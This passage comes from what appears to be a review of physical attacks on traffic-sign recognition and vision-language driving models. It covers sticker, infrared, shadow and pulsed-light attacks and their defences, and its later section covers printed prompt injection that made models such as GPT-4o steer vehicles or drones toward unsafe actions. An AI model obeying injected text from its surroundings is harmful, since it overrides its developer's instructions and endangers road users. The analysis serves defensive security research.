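| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The attack by Jia and colleagues worked on 89 per cent of images within 5 metres but on 3 per cent between 15 and 20 metres, where a car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have stored the sign already. The attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had a success rate of at least 57 per cent in every range, so it kept about half of its success.

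Oddly, two of the attacks appear more successful on networks they were not designed for than on their own targets, probably because of the averaging. If one of the six networks misses the sign at every distance and the others usually find it, the average can still exceed the result for a single target that is weak at only one range. An average of 12 or 14 per cent may therefore combine a few networks that fail badly with several that hardly fail. The results on cars were similarly split, with two combinations that always worked and 28 that never did.

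The 51.6 per cent from the original papers is a share of images, whereas the 6.67 per cent from the car tests is a share of complete approaches. On the six other networks, which were research models, the team measured averages of 39.1 per cent of images and 12.6 per cent of approaches. The change of unit alone would thus account for much of the fall, even if production detectors were no sturdier than research models.

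Counting success by image understates attacks that make a false sign appear. By that count, the hiding attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* was about three times as successful on the target network as the appearing attack in the same paper. Counted by approach, the hiding attack succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time and the appearing attack 87.6 per cent. On the six other networks, the figures were 12.4 and 64.2 per cent. Some refinements also look pointless when success is counted by approach. One published improvement to appearing attacks raised the average per image from under 70 to over 80 per cent, but could at most raise the estimate for a whole approach from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

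These estimates rest on assumptions that the tests on the cars could not confirm. The formulas treat the moments as independent, but the light, print and detector stay much the same during one approach, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, an attack with a 0.9 chance per moment would hide the sign in 90 per cent of approaches rather than 35 per cent. The all-or-nothing results on the cars suggest that the links are strong. The estimates also treat the share of images in which an attack works as its chance of working for a whole moment, which overstates its success. At 30 images a second, an attack that fails on half the images leaves about 15 clear views each second, which is probably enough for a car to store the sign.

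The storage time is also uncertain. The memory test showed only that one second is enough, so the team averaged its results over every value from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. Over 30 metres, that range gives from about two moments to more than fifty. The percentages are therefore rough, but the direction of the effect is secure, because any car with such a memory is harder to hide a real sign from and easier to deceive with a false one.

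The same asymmetry helps a defence against hiding attacks, which has to restore the sign only once during the approach, whereas a defence against false signs has to work every time. If software meant to spare anything marked with a red cross remembered the emblems it detected, it would protect an ambulance whose cross the camera sometimes misses, but a single false detection could shield a military vehicle for as long as the memory lasted.

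Neither formula covers misreadings such as McAfee's 85. If a car keeps its first reading of a sign, an error in that reading persists and later errors have no effect. If each new reading replaces the last, the car uses the limit it read last before passing the sign. The Irvine team did not test which rule the cars follow.

### How far the car tests reach

The tests were run at 5 mph, a speed at which a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres. At 25 mph it takes less than three, so the slow car has five times as many chances to detect and store the sign. If storing takes a second and an attack works at each moment with probability 0.9, the team's formula gives a success rate of 24 per cent at 5 mph and 75 per cent at 25 mph. The low speed makes the 28 failures on the roof weaker evidence of safety on a street and the two successes stronger evidence of danger, because the attack had to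 keep the sign hidden throughout a very slow approach by a car that stores the signs it detects.

Three runs per combination is also a small number. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight, and an attack that works in all three may not be perfectly reliable. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that a few more runs would be unlikely to change results that never varied. That is plausible for runs on the same afternoon with the same print, but the results may not hold on other days. Testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, and the team estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed.

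The overall result is more reliable than that for any single combination. If each combination counts as one trial, two successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 22 per cent, still far below 51.6 per cent. This range assumes the combinations are independent, but many share a car or an attack.

None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt all three attacks from the papers, with advice from those teams. On the original target models, the rebuilt attacks hid signs in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of images, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent in the papers. The copies worked about as well as the originals or better, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the failures.

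The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high. It includes the sales of all five listed brands, although the team tested only four and listed the fifth as a decoy. The four tested brands' share would be between about 19 and 30 per cent, depending on which brand was the decoy. The estimate is also based on the assumption that one model represents everything a brand sells, but systems within a brand may differ, as two generations of Mobileye camera did in McAfee's test.

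The team informed all the manufacturers of the results and agreed with them to keep the cars anonymous. This protects drivers as well as companies, since nobody can look up which car to target. But owners of the vulnerable model don't know they have it, and other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same car or find out whether the maker has fixed the fault.

The team watched the display and did not measure how a car responded to a missing sign. In a car with driver assistance, the driver can still see a stop sign that never appears on the dashboard, so the danger depends on how much the driver relies on the display. A driverless taxi has no driver to see the sign, but it may carry other sensors and detailed maps, and the study did not include one. The university's press release (UC Irvine, 2025) blurred this difference by saying that stickers could confuse "self-driving vehicles" and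 quoting one of the researchers on Waymo's 150,000 driverless rides a week. It also said that the attacks could make nonexistent signs appear, and quoted Wang as saying that memory makes a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected". The team had tested only hiding signs on the cars, and its evidence on false signs came from research networks and the formulas.

### False signs on production cars

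Later in 2025, Ma and colleagues tested their logo-like pictures on cars from two leading brands, which they did not name. One car could not read stop signs, so they used a false 5 km/h limit for that car and a false children-crossing sign for the other. They drove each car past the picture ten times in each arrangement on a sunny afternoon, while a researcher in the back watched the displays. After every run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success could not carry over into the next run. They took this precaution from the Irvine study.

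The 97 per cent success rate in these runs fits the memory argument, but it is not directly comparable with the 6.67 per cent for hidden signs because the cars, signs and attacks all differed. The pictures had also transferred unusually well between research networks, where memory played no part. A fair test would try hiding and appearing attacks of similar strength on the same car.

A car that displays a stop sign also does not necessarily brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where a vehicle stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for three earlier kinds of false sign. They attribute the difference to the distance at which the signs were recognised. In their outdoor recordings, a detector recognised their sign from as far as 30 metres, but the false sign from *Seeing isn't Believing* only from about 15 metres, which left the simulated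 car too little time to react. SysAA counts a late detection as a full success as long as the sign appears before the car has passed. This is reasonable for a speed limit, which applies from the sign onwards, but it overstates the effect of a false stop sign on the car's movement.

Closing this gap requires tests in which a real vehicle acts on what its camera detects and its movement changes the next image. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the need for such tests as a central reason for its hardware experiments, citing the failed attacks in simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues. Among the tests on cars sold to the public, only McAfee's recorded a change in speed caused by an altered sign, and the car had a camera that Tesla stopped using in 2016.

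## Infrared light, shadows and projections on road signs

The altered signs that researchers tested on production cars carried tape, stickers or printed pictures. Light can also mislead sign recognition, and infrared light is the clearest case because people cannot see it and so read the sign as before. Most sticker studies only assume that drivers still read the sign correctly.

### Why some cameras register infrared

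The silicon in a camera's sensor responds to visible light and to near-infrared light, which has wavelengths from about 780 to 1,000 nanometres. Each point on the sensor measures how much light arrives but not its wavelength, so the maker covers each point with a red, green or blue filter to get a colour image. These filters let some infrared through, and the camera records it as a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange.

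Most cameras therefore have another filter that blocks infrared, so that the colours in the image match what people see. Some makers of car cameras leave it out because the extra light helps at night. They seldom disclose this, so nobody outside the industry knows how many cars are exposed. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues state in *Invisible Reflections* (2024) that, to the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3's cameras lack the filter, but they did not test that car.

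### Laser reflections, 2024

Sato and colleagues shone an infrared laser onto real stop signs and 25 mph signs and recorded them with four cameras, two of them made for cars. They removed the infrared filter from one of the car cameras.

Indoors, with the main car camera 3 metres from the sign, the attack succeeded in every trial against every detector and classifier. As a control, the team aimed the laser at random parts of the signs, which defeated the networks in at most 20 per cent of trials on the stop sign but in 10 to 100 per cent on the speed limit sign. The detector that failed in every one of these trials on the speed limit sign had scored only 18 out of 100 on clean images, so its failures are weak evidence about the attack.

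The stop sign was harder to attack than the speed limit sign. YOLO v3 missed it in every trial at 6 metres, the distance for which the team had designed the attack, but detected it in every trial at 4, 5 and 7 metres. When the team tried its stop-sign attacks on classifiers with a different design, only one of six pairings succeeded, compared with all six for the speed limit sign. The team attributes this to the reflection standing out less on red than on white.

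For the moving test, the team put the camera in a car and drove towards the signs from 12 metres away, at 5, 8 and 13 km/h, by day and by night. The classifiers, which received cropped images, misread the speed limit sign in at least 99 per cent of images and the stop sign in 80 to 100 per cent. The team had little control over which wrong label a sign received. At night, the wrong label for the speed limit sign matched the one predicted by simulation in at most 31 per cent of images.

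These rates come from a short approach in weak light. At 12 metres, a car doing 50 km/h should already be braking hard. The daytime test took place at 982 lux, about as bright as a heavily overcast day, and full daylight is at least ten times brighter. Indoors, the attack on the stop sign weakened sharply above 230 lux. Sato and colleagues thought the attack unlikely to work in strong sunshine without a more hazardous laser, which they did not try for safety reasons.

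### An infrared display, 2026

Later research on this kind of light includes *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025). Most recently, *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, June 2026) tested a display that emits infrared patterns at a sign and can be switched on remotely. The tests used a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, a camera without an infrared filter, and 12 models: seven classifiers trained on German signs, three general image classifiers and two detectors. The attacker needed no knowledge of a model's internal workings.

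The team filmed each sign with a stationary camera for 30 seconds at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. The two classifiers it studied in most detail misread the stop sign in 41 to 100 per cent of images, and the 30 km/h sign in 2 to 17 per cent at 5 metres and 41 to 100 per cent from 10 metres onwards. Distance had an even stronger effect on how the other ten models read the stop sign. Seven of them read it correctly in every image at 5 metres, but eight misread it in every image at 20 metres. The 30 km/h sign was easier to attack with these ten models, and most of them often misread it even at 5 metres.

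Wu and colleagues found the reverse with a printed patch, which had no effect beyond 12 metres. An attack that works from a distance and weakens close up is effective while a car has to decide whether to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h that first recognises a stop sign at 5 metres cannot stop in time. The outcome is less clear for a speed limit sign, because a car that updates its reading until it passes the sign may still end up with the right number.

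The team also filmed the signs with the display in place but its light off, and the models then read nearly all images correctly. This control shows that the light caused the errors, whereas a sticker may succeed simply by covering part of the sign. However, one of the eight models that failed on every image at 20 metres also misread the stop sign at that distance with the light off, so its result is weak evidence of the light's effect.

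In the moving test, a car in an indoor car park approached the 30 km/h sign from 30 metres away at no more than 10 km/h. Over five runs, the seven classifiers trained on German signs misread between 23 and 98 per cent of the images. The most resistant one misread 23 to 60 per cent, depending on the run, and one of the weakest misread 74 to 98 per cent.

The most common wrong reading in the stationary tests was "no vehicles", the sign that closes a road to traffic. That reading would be somewhat implausible for a car already driving on an open road. Misreading a sign as a higher speed limit would be more dangerous, but this was the most common error in only a few test conditions.

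The display works only at dusk, at night or indoors, because it depends on the long exposures that cameras use in dim light. Kühr and colleagues did not test a production car, arguing that planning and control differ too much between makes. Their results therefore apply only to the models and don't show whether a car that tracks signs, remembers them or checks them against a map would act on the error.

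### Shadows, stripes and reflections

Visible light can have similar effects. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tests classifiers of the kind used in the 2017 sticker experiment on speed limit signs with shadows cast on them. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses light that flickers too fast for people to notice. Most camera sensors expose their rows of pixels one after another (a "rolling shutter"), so the flicker leaves coloured stripes in the image of a sign that looks evenly lit to a driver.

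Other researchers have projected patterns onto signs, but according to Sato and colleagues, this earlier work, including SLAP by Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), succeeded only in particular lighting, such as at night. *WIP* (2024), a work-in-progress conference paper by Tsuruoka and colleagues, describes patches that become active when a car's headlights strike them. In a study by Hsiao and colleagues, which Gupta and Passerone summarise, reflected sunlight turned a 30 into an 80.

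A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the summary or abstract on which the row is based.

| Kind of light | Sign and software | Indoors or outdoors | Moving camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow (Zhong and colleagues) | 25 mph sign, one classifier | Outdoors, by day | Yes | All 220 images misread, 95.9% as 35 mph |
| Shadow from artificial light (Zhong and colleagues) | Four speed limit signs, one classifier | Indoors | Yes, at walking pace | 95–100% of images misread, depending on the sign |
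| Reflected sunlight (Hsiao and colleagues, in Gupta and Passerone) | 30 km/h sign, one classifier | – | – | Sign read as 80 km/h; no rate |
| Projected pattern (SLAP, in Sato and colleagues) | Road signs | – | – | Success only in particular lighting; no rate |
| Rolling-shutter stripes (Guo and colleagues) | Stop sign, one classifier | Outdoors, by day | Yes, about 10 km/h | 73–82% of images misread on average; 82–83% read as a chosen sign if the attacker had access to the car |
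| Night-time retroreflection (*WIP*) | Road signs | – | – | Most effective at night; no rate |

Only the shadow and stripe studies report success rates from a moving camera, and both tested their attacks on classifiers. Zhong and colleagues cropped the outdoor images by hand, and their classifiers are easier to mislead than most. Guo and colleagues also included a detector, which still drew its box around the sign almost perfectly. The error arose afterwards, when the classifier labelled the contents of the box.

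The widely quoted rates of 94 and 97 per cent for the stripes come from the best single runs. To reach 97 per cent, the attacker also needed physical access to the victim's car, for instance during a repair. In the version without such access, the attacker still needs detailed knowledge of the car's camera and has to track the car continuously. This is much harder than using a sticker, which needs no attention once it is on the sign.

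Gupta and Passerone also describe how fake signs on electronic displays can make a car brake or exceed the speed limit. These signs are forgeries, like the home-made ones that a YouTube channel used on a Tesla.

### When the sign looks normal afterwards

After a crash, investigators can find a sticker, photograph it and test it on the same model of car, but a laser leaves nothing on the sign. The infrared display has to be attached to the sign, but it hardly changes the sign's appearance when its light is off, and its operator can remove it quickly. Retroreflective patches also need light to work, but they are stickers, so an inspector can look for them with a torch.

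A shadow on a sign moves away with the sun, so nobody has to remove it. Zhong and colleagues simulated the sun's movement for eight German speed limit signs, and the classifier's errors lasted from under a minute to several minutes. An hour later, an inspector would find the sign undamaged, and the software would read it correctly. The only remaining evidence would be the camera's images, if the car had stored them. Sato and colleagues point out that because drivers generally cannot see those images, an infrared attack would be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction.

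An attacker can also use light to target a single car by switching it on as that car approaches. A sticker affects every vulnerable car that passes, so complaints or data from many vehicles may eventually point to the sign. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety against light than against stickers.

These attacks depend on ambient light, which makes them less reliable but also harder to rule out by testing. A manufacturer that drives past a sign at noon learns little about an infrared display that works at dusk. By contrast, the printed false stop sign that Ma and colleagues tested worked far better in sunshine than at night. Tests have to cover both bright and dark conditions, and the success rate of a light-based attack is of little use unless the researchers also report how bright the surroundings were.

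### Light that spoils the image

In all these attacks, the camera captures a usable image in which the sign appears to mean something else. Light aimed at the camera can instead ruin the image. This leaves the sign and its lighting unchanged, so it is not a physical adversarial attack in the strict sense, but the car may still fail to read the sign.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, September 2026) examines the effect of pulsed light on high dynamic range (HDR) cameras. An HDR camera takes several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merges them, taking detail in bright areas from the short exposures and detail in dark areas from the long ones. The merging relies on the light staying the same throughout, but pulsed light adds more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged image can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

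The team tested seven cameras indoors and compared the pulses with continuous light of the same measured brightness. Half of the images from an iPhone 16 Pro lost more than 80 per cent of their brightness, as did a third of those from a home security camera. No images from four other cameras darkened that much, and three of these cameras mostly produced brighter images. The seventh, a control camera that takes only one exposure per image, lost more than half its brightness in 27 per cent of images and more than 80 per cent in 1 per cent. Strong pulses therefore also disturb cameras without HDR, although the most extreme darkening occurred mainly in cameras that use HDR or something similar.

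Outdoors, the team parked a car in front of several objects. The car was fitted with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. A traffic cone lost more than half its brightness in 23 per cent of images, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 91 per cent. The speed limit sign appeared brighter, with glare and lens flare around it, and its measured contrast rose. It did not darken in any image. The study shows that pulsed light can degrade the view around a sign, but not that it makes software miss or misread one.

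OpenPilot's screen normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but under pulsed light it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues could not see what the software had detected internally and do not claim that detection failed. They note that radar or lidar might still register a cone or a pedestrian, but could not replace the camera in reading signs. In their simulations, the effect was strong only at night. By day, it changed the image's brightness by less than about 8 per cent, even at the shortest distance.

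### Filters and infrared detectors

An infrared filter blocks the unwanted light before it reaches the sensor. Kühr and colleagues filmed their display with and without a filter, using the same type of sensor both times. Both of their main classifiers misclassified every unfiltered image but classified every filtered image correctly, with an average confidence of about 93 per cent. The filter should work equally well for any model and against other attacks in the same band of light, because it leaves no infrared pattern in the image. It does not protect against shadows, projected patterns or visible pulses.

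An infrared filter worsens a camera's vision in the dark, which is why some makers omit it. Neither infrared study measured how many pedestrians or obstacles a car with the filter would detect too late, so makers cannot use the published evidence to weigh this loss against the gain in security. Fitting filters to cars already on the road may also be impractical.

Both teams therefore tried to detect infrared in software. The detector by Sato and colleagues checks for speckle, a fine pattern of bright and dark dots that appears when laser light scatters off a rough surface and the scattered waves interfere. The software crops the sign from the image and keeps only areas with the false colours that infrared produces on that camera. It then separates fine detail from gradual changes in brightness, and reports an attack if more than 1 per cent of the selected area contains fine detail.

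On 75 attacked and 75 clean images taken by day, the detector caught 96 per cent of attacks and raised a false alarm on 2.7 per cent of clean images. At night it caught 92 per cent, with false alarms on 6.7 per cent. The study's introduction combines the daytime detection rate with the night-time false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rates correspond to only two and five images, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

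Even the lower rate is too high if a single alarm makes a car treat a sign as unreliable. A car approaching a sign at 50 km/h captures about 108 images of it, so an ordinary sign would set off about three false alarms by day and seven at night. Requiring alarms on many images would remove most false alarms if they occurred at random, but a sign with an unusual texture might trigger them repeatedly. The detector would probably also miss the newer display, which does not use laser light and so should not produce speckle.

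Kühr and colleagues use colour instead to detect infrared light. Their software finds groups of neighbouring pixels in which red, green and blue are all at or near their maximum, and draws a box somewhat larger than each group. For each colour, it then counts the pixels in the box that are at the five highest brightness levels. If red and blue each have more of these pixels than green, it reports an infrared source, because their sensor registers infrared as magenta.

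They ran this check on more than 180,000 images. It detected between 55 and 99 per cent of attacked images, depending on the test, and raised only two false alarms on about 27,000 clean images. However, the clean images came from the same test scenes, and a street at night has brake lights, shop signs and other coloured lights that may interfere with the check. Each maker would also have to adapt it to its own sensor. Neither team reports testing its detector against an attacker who knows how it works.

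Sato and colleagues also tried PatchCleanser, a defence that offers a mathematical guarantee against patches, and found that it often vouched for wrong labels.

### Checking exposures and comparing images

Domeke and colleagues propose a defence against pulsed light that checks each exposure before the camera merges them. Their software measures the brightness of the short, medium and long exposures and compares each with a clean or recent reference. If one deviates too far, the software drops it or gives it almost no weight, and builds the image from the other two.

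In 756 simulated night scenes, the check detected the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the image's brightness fell from 60.5 to 12.6 per cent. But the test was easy in one respect, because only the long exposure was ever corrupted. The team did not try corrupting several exposures at once, and could not install the check in a commercial camera because the maker does not give access to the individual exposures.

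The check added a median of 109 milliseconds per image, during which time a car doing 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres. A camera taking 30 images a second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so the prototype could not check every image in real time, although the team had not optimised it for speed. Dropping an exposure also loses some detail, and a sudden but harmless change in lighting could trigger the check. The check would not detect steady light, which affects all the exposures consistently, so a shadow or a projected pattern would need a different defence.

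Comparing successive images can reveal a light attack if its effect varies from one image to the next. Guo and colleagues measured this variation as entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of images in a 1.5-second window that receive label *i*. If every image gets the same label, *H* is zero. An older stripe attack that did not control timing made the classifier misread 54.5 per cent of images, but the most common wrong label appeared in only 22.4 per cent, and the average entropy was 2.55. A car could treat such erratic readings as a fault and hand control to the driver or stop safely. The newer versions produced much steadier labels, and their average entropy was mostly below 1.3.

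In the outdoor shadow test by Zhong and colleagues, the classifier read nearly 96 per cent of the images as the same wrong speed limit, so a majority vote across the images would have produced the same error. Retraining on images with random shadows made their networks harder to mislead.

Comparison also takes time. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 metres during a 1.5-second window. If a sign comes into view at 50 metres, the car has only 22 metres in which it can still decide to brake gently, so a single window uses up almost all of that distance. A shorter window would leave the car more room to brake but make it more likely to mistake a few ordinary errors for an attack. With the infrared display, the inconsistency may appear too late even for a short window, because several models misread the stop sign at 20 metres and read it correctly at 5, when the car could no longer stop in time.

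## Printed text that a vision-language model obeys

A sign classifier can only choose from a fixed list of signs. One network in the 2017 sticker experiment distinguished 17 American signs, so an attacker could at worst make it pick the wrong one. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, and some experimental cars and drones use one to choose their next action. The model reads any writing in view, including shop fronts and hand-held placards, and that writing can change its decision even if it never mistakes one sign for another.

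A vision-language model typically has three parts. A vision encoder turns the camera image into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A second component does the same with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A language model then processes both series together and writes its answer a few letters at a time. Words on a placard therefore reach the language model in much the same form as words from the developer, and nothing in this basic design marks which of them has authority. Researchers call an attack that exploits this a prompt injection. Earlier examples mostly hid instructions in documents or web pages, but a printed sign can carry them too.

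These signs fit the definition of a physical adversarial attack only loosely, because the software reads them correctly, just as people do. The error is that it then acts on text from an unknown source.

### The CHAI experiments

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on driving, drone landing and drone tracking, and then on a small robot car. Their paper's title, *CHAI*, stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that controls a machine. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, presented the work at a security conference in 2026.

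The attacker in this study can put a printed sign or a screen in the camera's view but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. The test is black-box, but the attacker knows the vehicle's task and system prompt and can send the model images and see its answers. The team argues that such prompts often appear in product documents or leak. That may be true of some products, but a maker that keeps its prompt secret would face a weaker attacker than the one tested.

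The driving task used DriveLM, a research system that answers a chain of questions about six photographs taken around a car and then names a safe action. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between a crowded roof and an empty one. In the tracking task, a system called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car. The driving photographs came from real streets, and the drone images came from a simulator. The whole study used little more than a hundred images.

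An attack counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, such as driving on, choosing the dangerous roof or identifying a civilian car as the police car. For driving, the team treated the model's most common answer over eleven runs without a sign as correct. The paper reports success rates of up to 81.8 per cent for driving, 72.8 per cent for landing and 95.5 per cent for tracking. The tracking figure comes from the paper's introduction, but the highest tracking rate in its main results is 92.5 per cent.

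The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on images the team had not used to develop the signs, and in the robot-car test. GPT-4o is a commercial OpenAI model, several generations old by late 2026, and InternVL2.5 is a smaller model that anyone can download.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
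| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robot car | 4.3% | 87.8–92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1–54.3% |

InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer for a third of the driving images even with no sign present. The sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, and the stated margins of error overlap. GPT-4o rarely gave the attacker's answer without a sign, so its results are much stronger evidence of the signs' effect.

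GPT-4o did not obey every sign. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM rightly stopped despite a sign telling it to go on, and it ignored a second sign with different wording. When a third sign used the same word as the second but looked slightly different, the model proceeded. The model can evidently consider the people in the road as well as the sign, but a change in the sign that would mean nothing to a driver may change its decision.

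In the robot car test, the researchers parked a second small vehicle in the car's path, so the right command was to stop. The often-quoted attack success rate of at least 87 per cent applies only to GPT-4o. The paper defines success as the car moving forward and colliding, but describes the evaluation as a set of photographs taken from the car under varied conditions. The rate therefore seems to count commands rather than crashes. In the trials without an attack, the team removed the sign instead of replacing it with a harmless one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the words from the effect of an unfamiliar object.

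GPT-4o's written explanations suggest that the words did matter. They describe the vehicle ahead and the danger of a collision, then cite the sign as a reason to think moving forward was safe. Better obstacle detection would not have corrected this error, because the model had already detected the obstacle.

In the tracking result, the attacker's sign put a false police marking on a civilian car, which might also mislead a person, at least from the air. This is more like deceiving a Tesla with home-made speed limit signs than giving a model a command.

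### From a written answer to a moving vehicle

Only one of the experiments with reported rates clearly followed a decision through to the vehicle's movement. In a flight simulator, a drone could land on a clear roof or on one with debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When a sign declared the roof with debris safe, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs, even though its height, its angle and the light kept changing.

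In the driving test, DriveLM only answered questions about still photographs, and no car acted on its answers. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, a UC Santa Cruz news release, nevertheless reports "81.8% success on driverless cars". The CHAI study does not show that any car on sale would obey a printed instruction.

How much a model's written output affects its driving also varies between systems. *LaWanle* (2026) examined Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan. The model planned to keep its current speed whether it had written that it should stop, yield or go. In another system, *GridDriver* (2026) found that inserting false reasoning before the plan changed the planned path even though the camera images stayed the same. An attack success rate measured on written output could therefore overstate the danger in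 one vehicle but be fairly accurate in another.

### An attacker who does not know the question

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the user's prompt. Their attacker knew little more than the name of the model or system and could not test signs on the target. The team tested ten models in two simulators on question answering, task planning and navigation. Most attack success rates were above 70 per cent, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, followed the signs in only 16 to 35 per cent of cases.

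The team also used six of the models to steer a small camera-equipped vehicle through offices and along an outdoor road. Success rates ranged from 80 to 98 per cent. They fell steeply with distance, from 81–99 per cent at 1 metre to 5–36 per cent at 5 metres, where volunteers also found the text hard to read. A car in traffic has to react from much farther away, so these results apply more to slow robots than to road traffic.

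The scoring favored the attack because a trial counted as a success if the model's output contained a particular word from the sign. This test is reasonable for navigation, where the model had to choose from a short list of actions. But in a free-form answer, a model that mentioned the sign and refused to follow it would also have counted as hijacked.

### Patches beside a simulated road

Other researchers have attacked driving models using patches with no readable message. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed patches on advertising panels in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, and they tried to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, a car passed a billboard on a motorway at 85 km/h, and they tried to make the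 model recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

The team tested three research models that use only cameras. The table shows the share of images from both scenes in which each model recommended the unsafe action, and the share of crossing images in which its description mentioned the pedestrian.

| Model | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, with patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
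|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

In the crossing scene, LeapVAD gave the unsafe advice in 68.4 per cent of images and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 per cent. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so the model did both in at least 16.6 per cent of images. This looks like the robot car's error, in which the model registered the obstacle and drove on. However, the count of mentions is crude because it came from searching the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", so a sentence about an empty crossing would also have counted.

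On average, the longest unbroken run of unsafe advice lasted 6.2 to 7.8 images, taken half a second apart, and Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a vote over three to five images would not have helped. The exact lengths are doubtful, because LeapVAD's motorway average of 7.8 images seems too high. The billboard came into view at about 80 metres, which a car at 85 km/h covers in 3.4 seconds, leaving time for about seven images.

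A companion study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* by Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), tested whether a patch developed for one of these models works on the others. On the crossing, patches succeeded in 72 to 84 per cent of cases on their own target and in 58 to 72 per cent on the other two models. The study calculates a "transfer rate" by dividing a patch's success rate on another model by its rate on its own target. The paper understates this figure for the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, giving 0.85. The patch succeeded in 72.1 per cent of cases on OmniDrive and 71.7 per cent on LeapVAD, so the transfer rate should be 1.01.

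Both studies counted recommendations and reported no collision rate. The companion study ran each pairing only five times per scene, and the images within a run resemble one another. The authors cite earlier work to argue that weaknesses found in simulation carry over reliably to physical systems. However, the published stickers mostly failed on production cars, which is a reason for caution. The authors say the next step is to run trials with real displays on a closed course.

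The CHAI team had much less success with a patch. Against the LLaVA model in the landing task, a patch that covered most of the roof worked in 10 per cent of cases, and one that filled nearly two-thirds of the image worked in 40 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, scenes and methods all differed, but they show that quoting a single success rate for patches on vision-language models could be misleading.

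### Does general knowledge help?

Vision-language models could plausibly read signs more safely than a classifier does. Their training data covers a large part of the internet, including what speed limits are for, so they might detect that a sign makes no sense where it stands. The best evidence for this is in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, by MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025). They trained six vision-language models on German road signs and tested them on signs with misleading shadows, made with the method of Zhong and colleagues. The models lost between 8.6 and 15.8 percentage points of accuracy, while two ordinary networks lost 39 and 73 points.

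The paper's abstract gives an average loss of under 8 per cent, but that figure also covers steering and vehicle detection, and all six models lost more than that on signs. General knowledge alone was also of little use, since the models correctly identified only 1 to 31 per cent of the clean signs before the extra training. The paper does not describe shadows designed specifically to fool the vision-language models. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) tested lighting attacks aimed at such models and found the models highly vulnerable.

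Training with the help of a language model can also give ordinary classifiers some of its robustness without making them able to follow printed instructions. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, classifiers trained this way read 12 of 16 photographs of an attacked sign correctly, compared with 6 without that help.

Other tests cast doubt on how much the models' answers depend on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that models mostly supported wrong answers with general safety maxims and invented details instead of evidence from the image. Models often confidently recommended an action even when given no image. When questions were reworded with a negation, the best model answered only 56.8 per cent correctly, close to chance. In *PhysPatch* (2025), six commercial models shown the same patch reported a stop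 sign that was not there.

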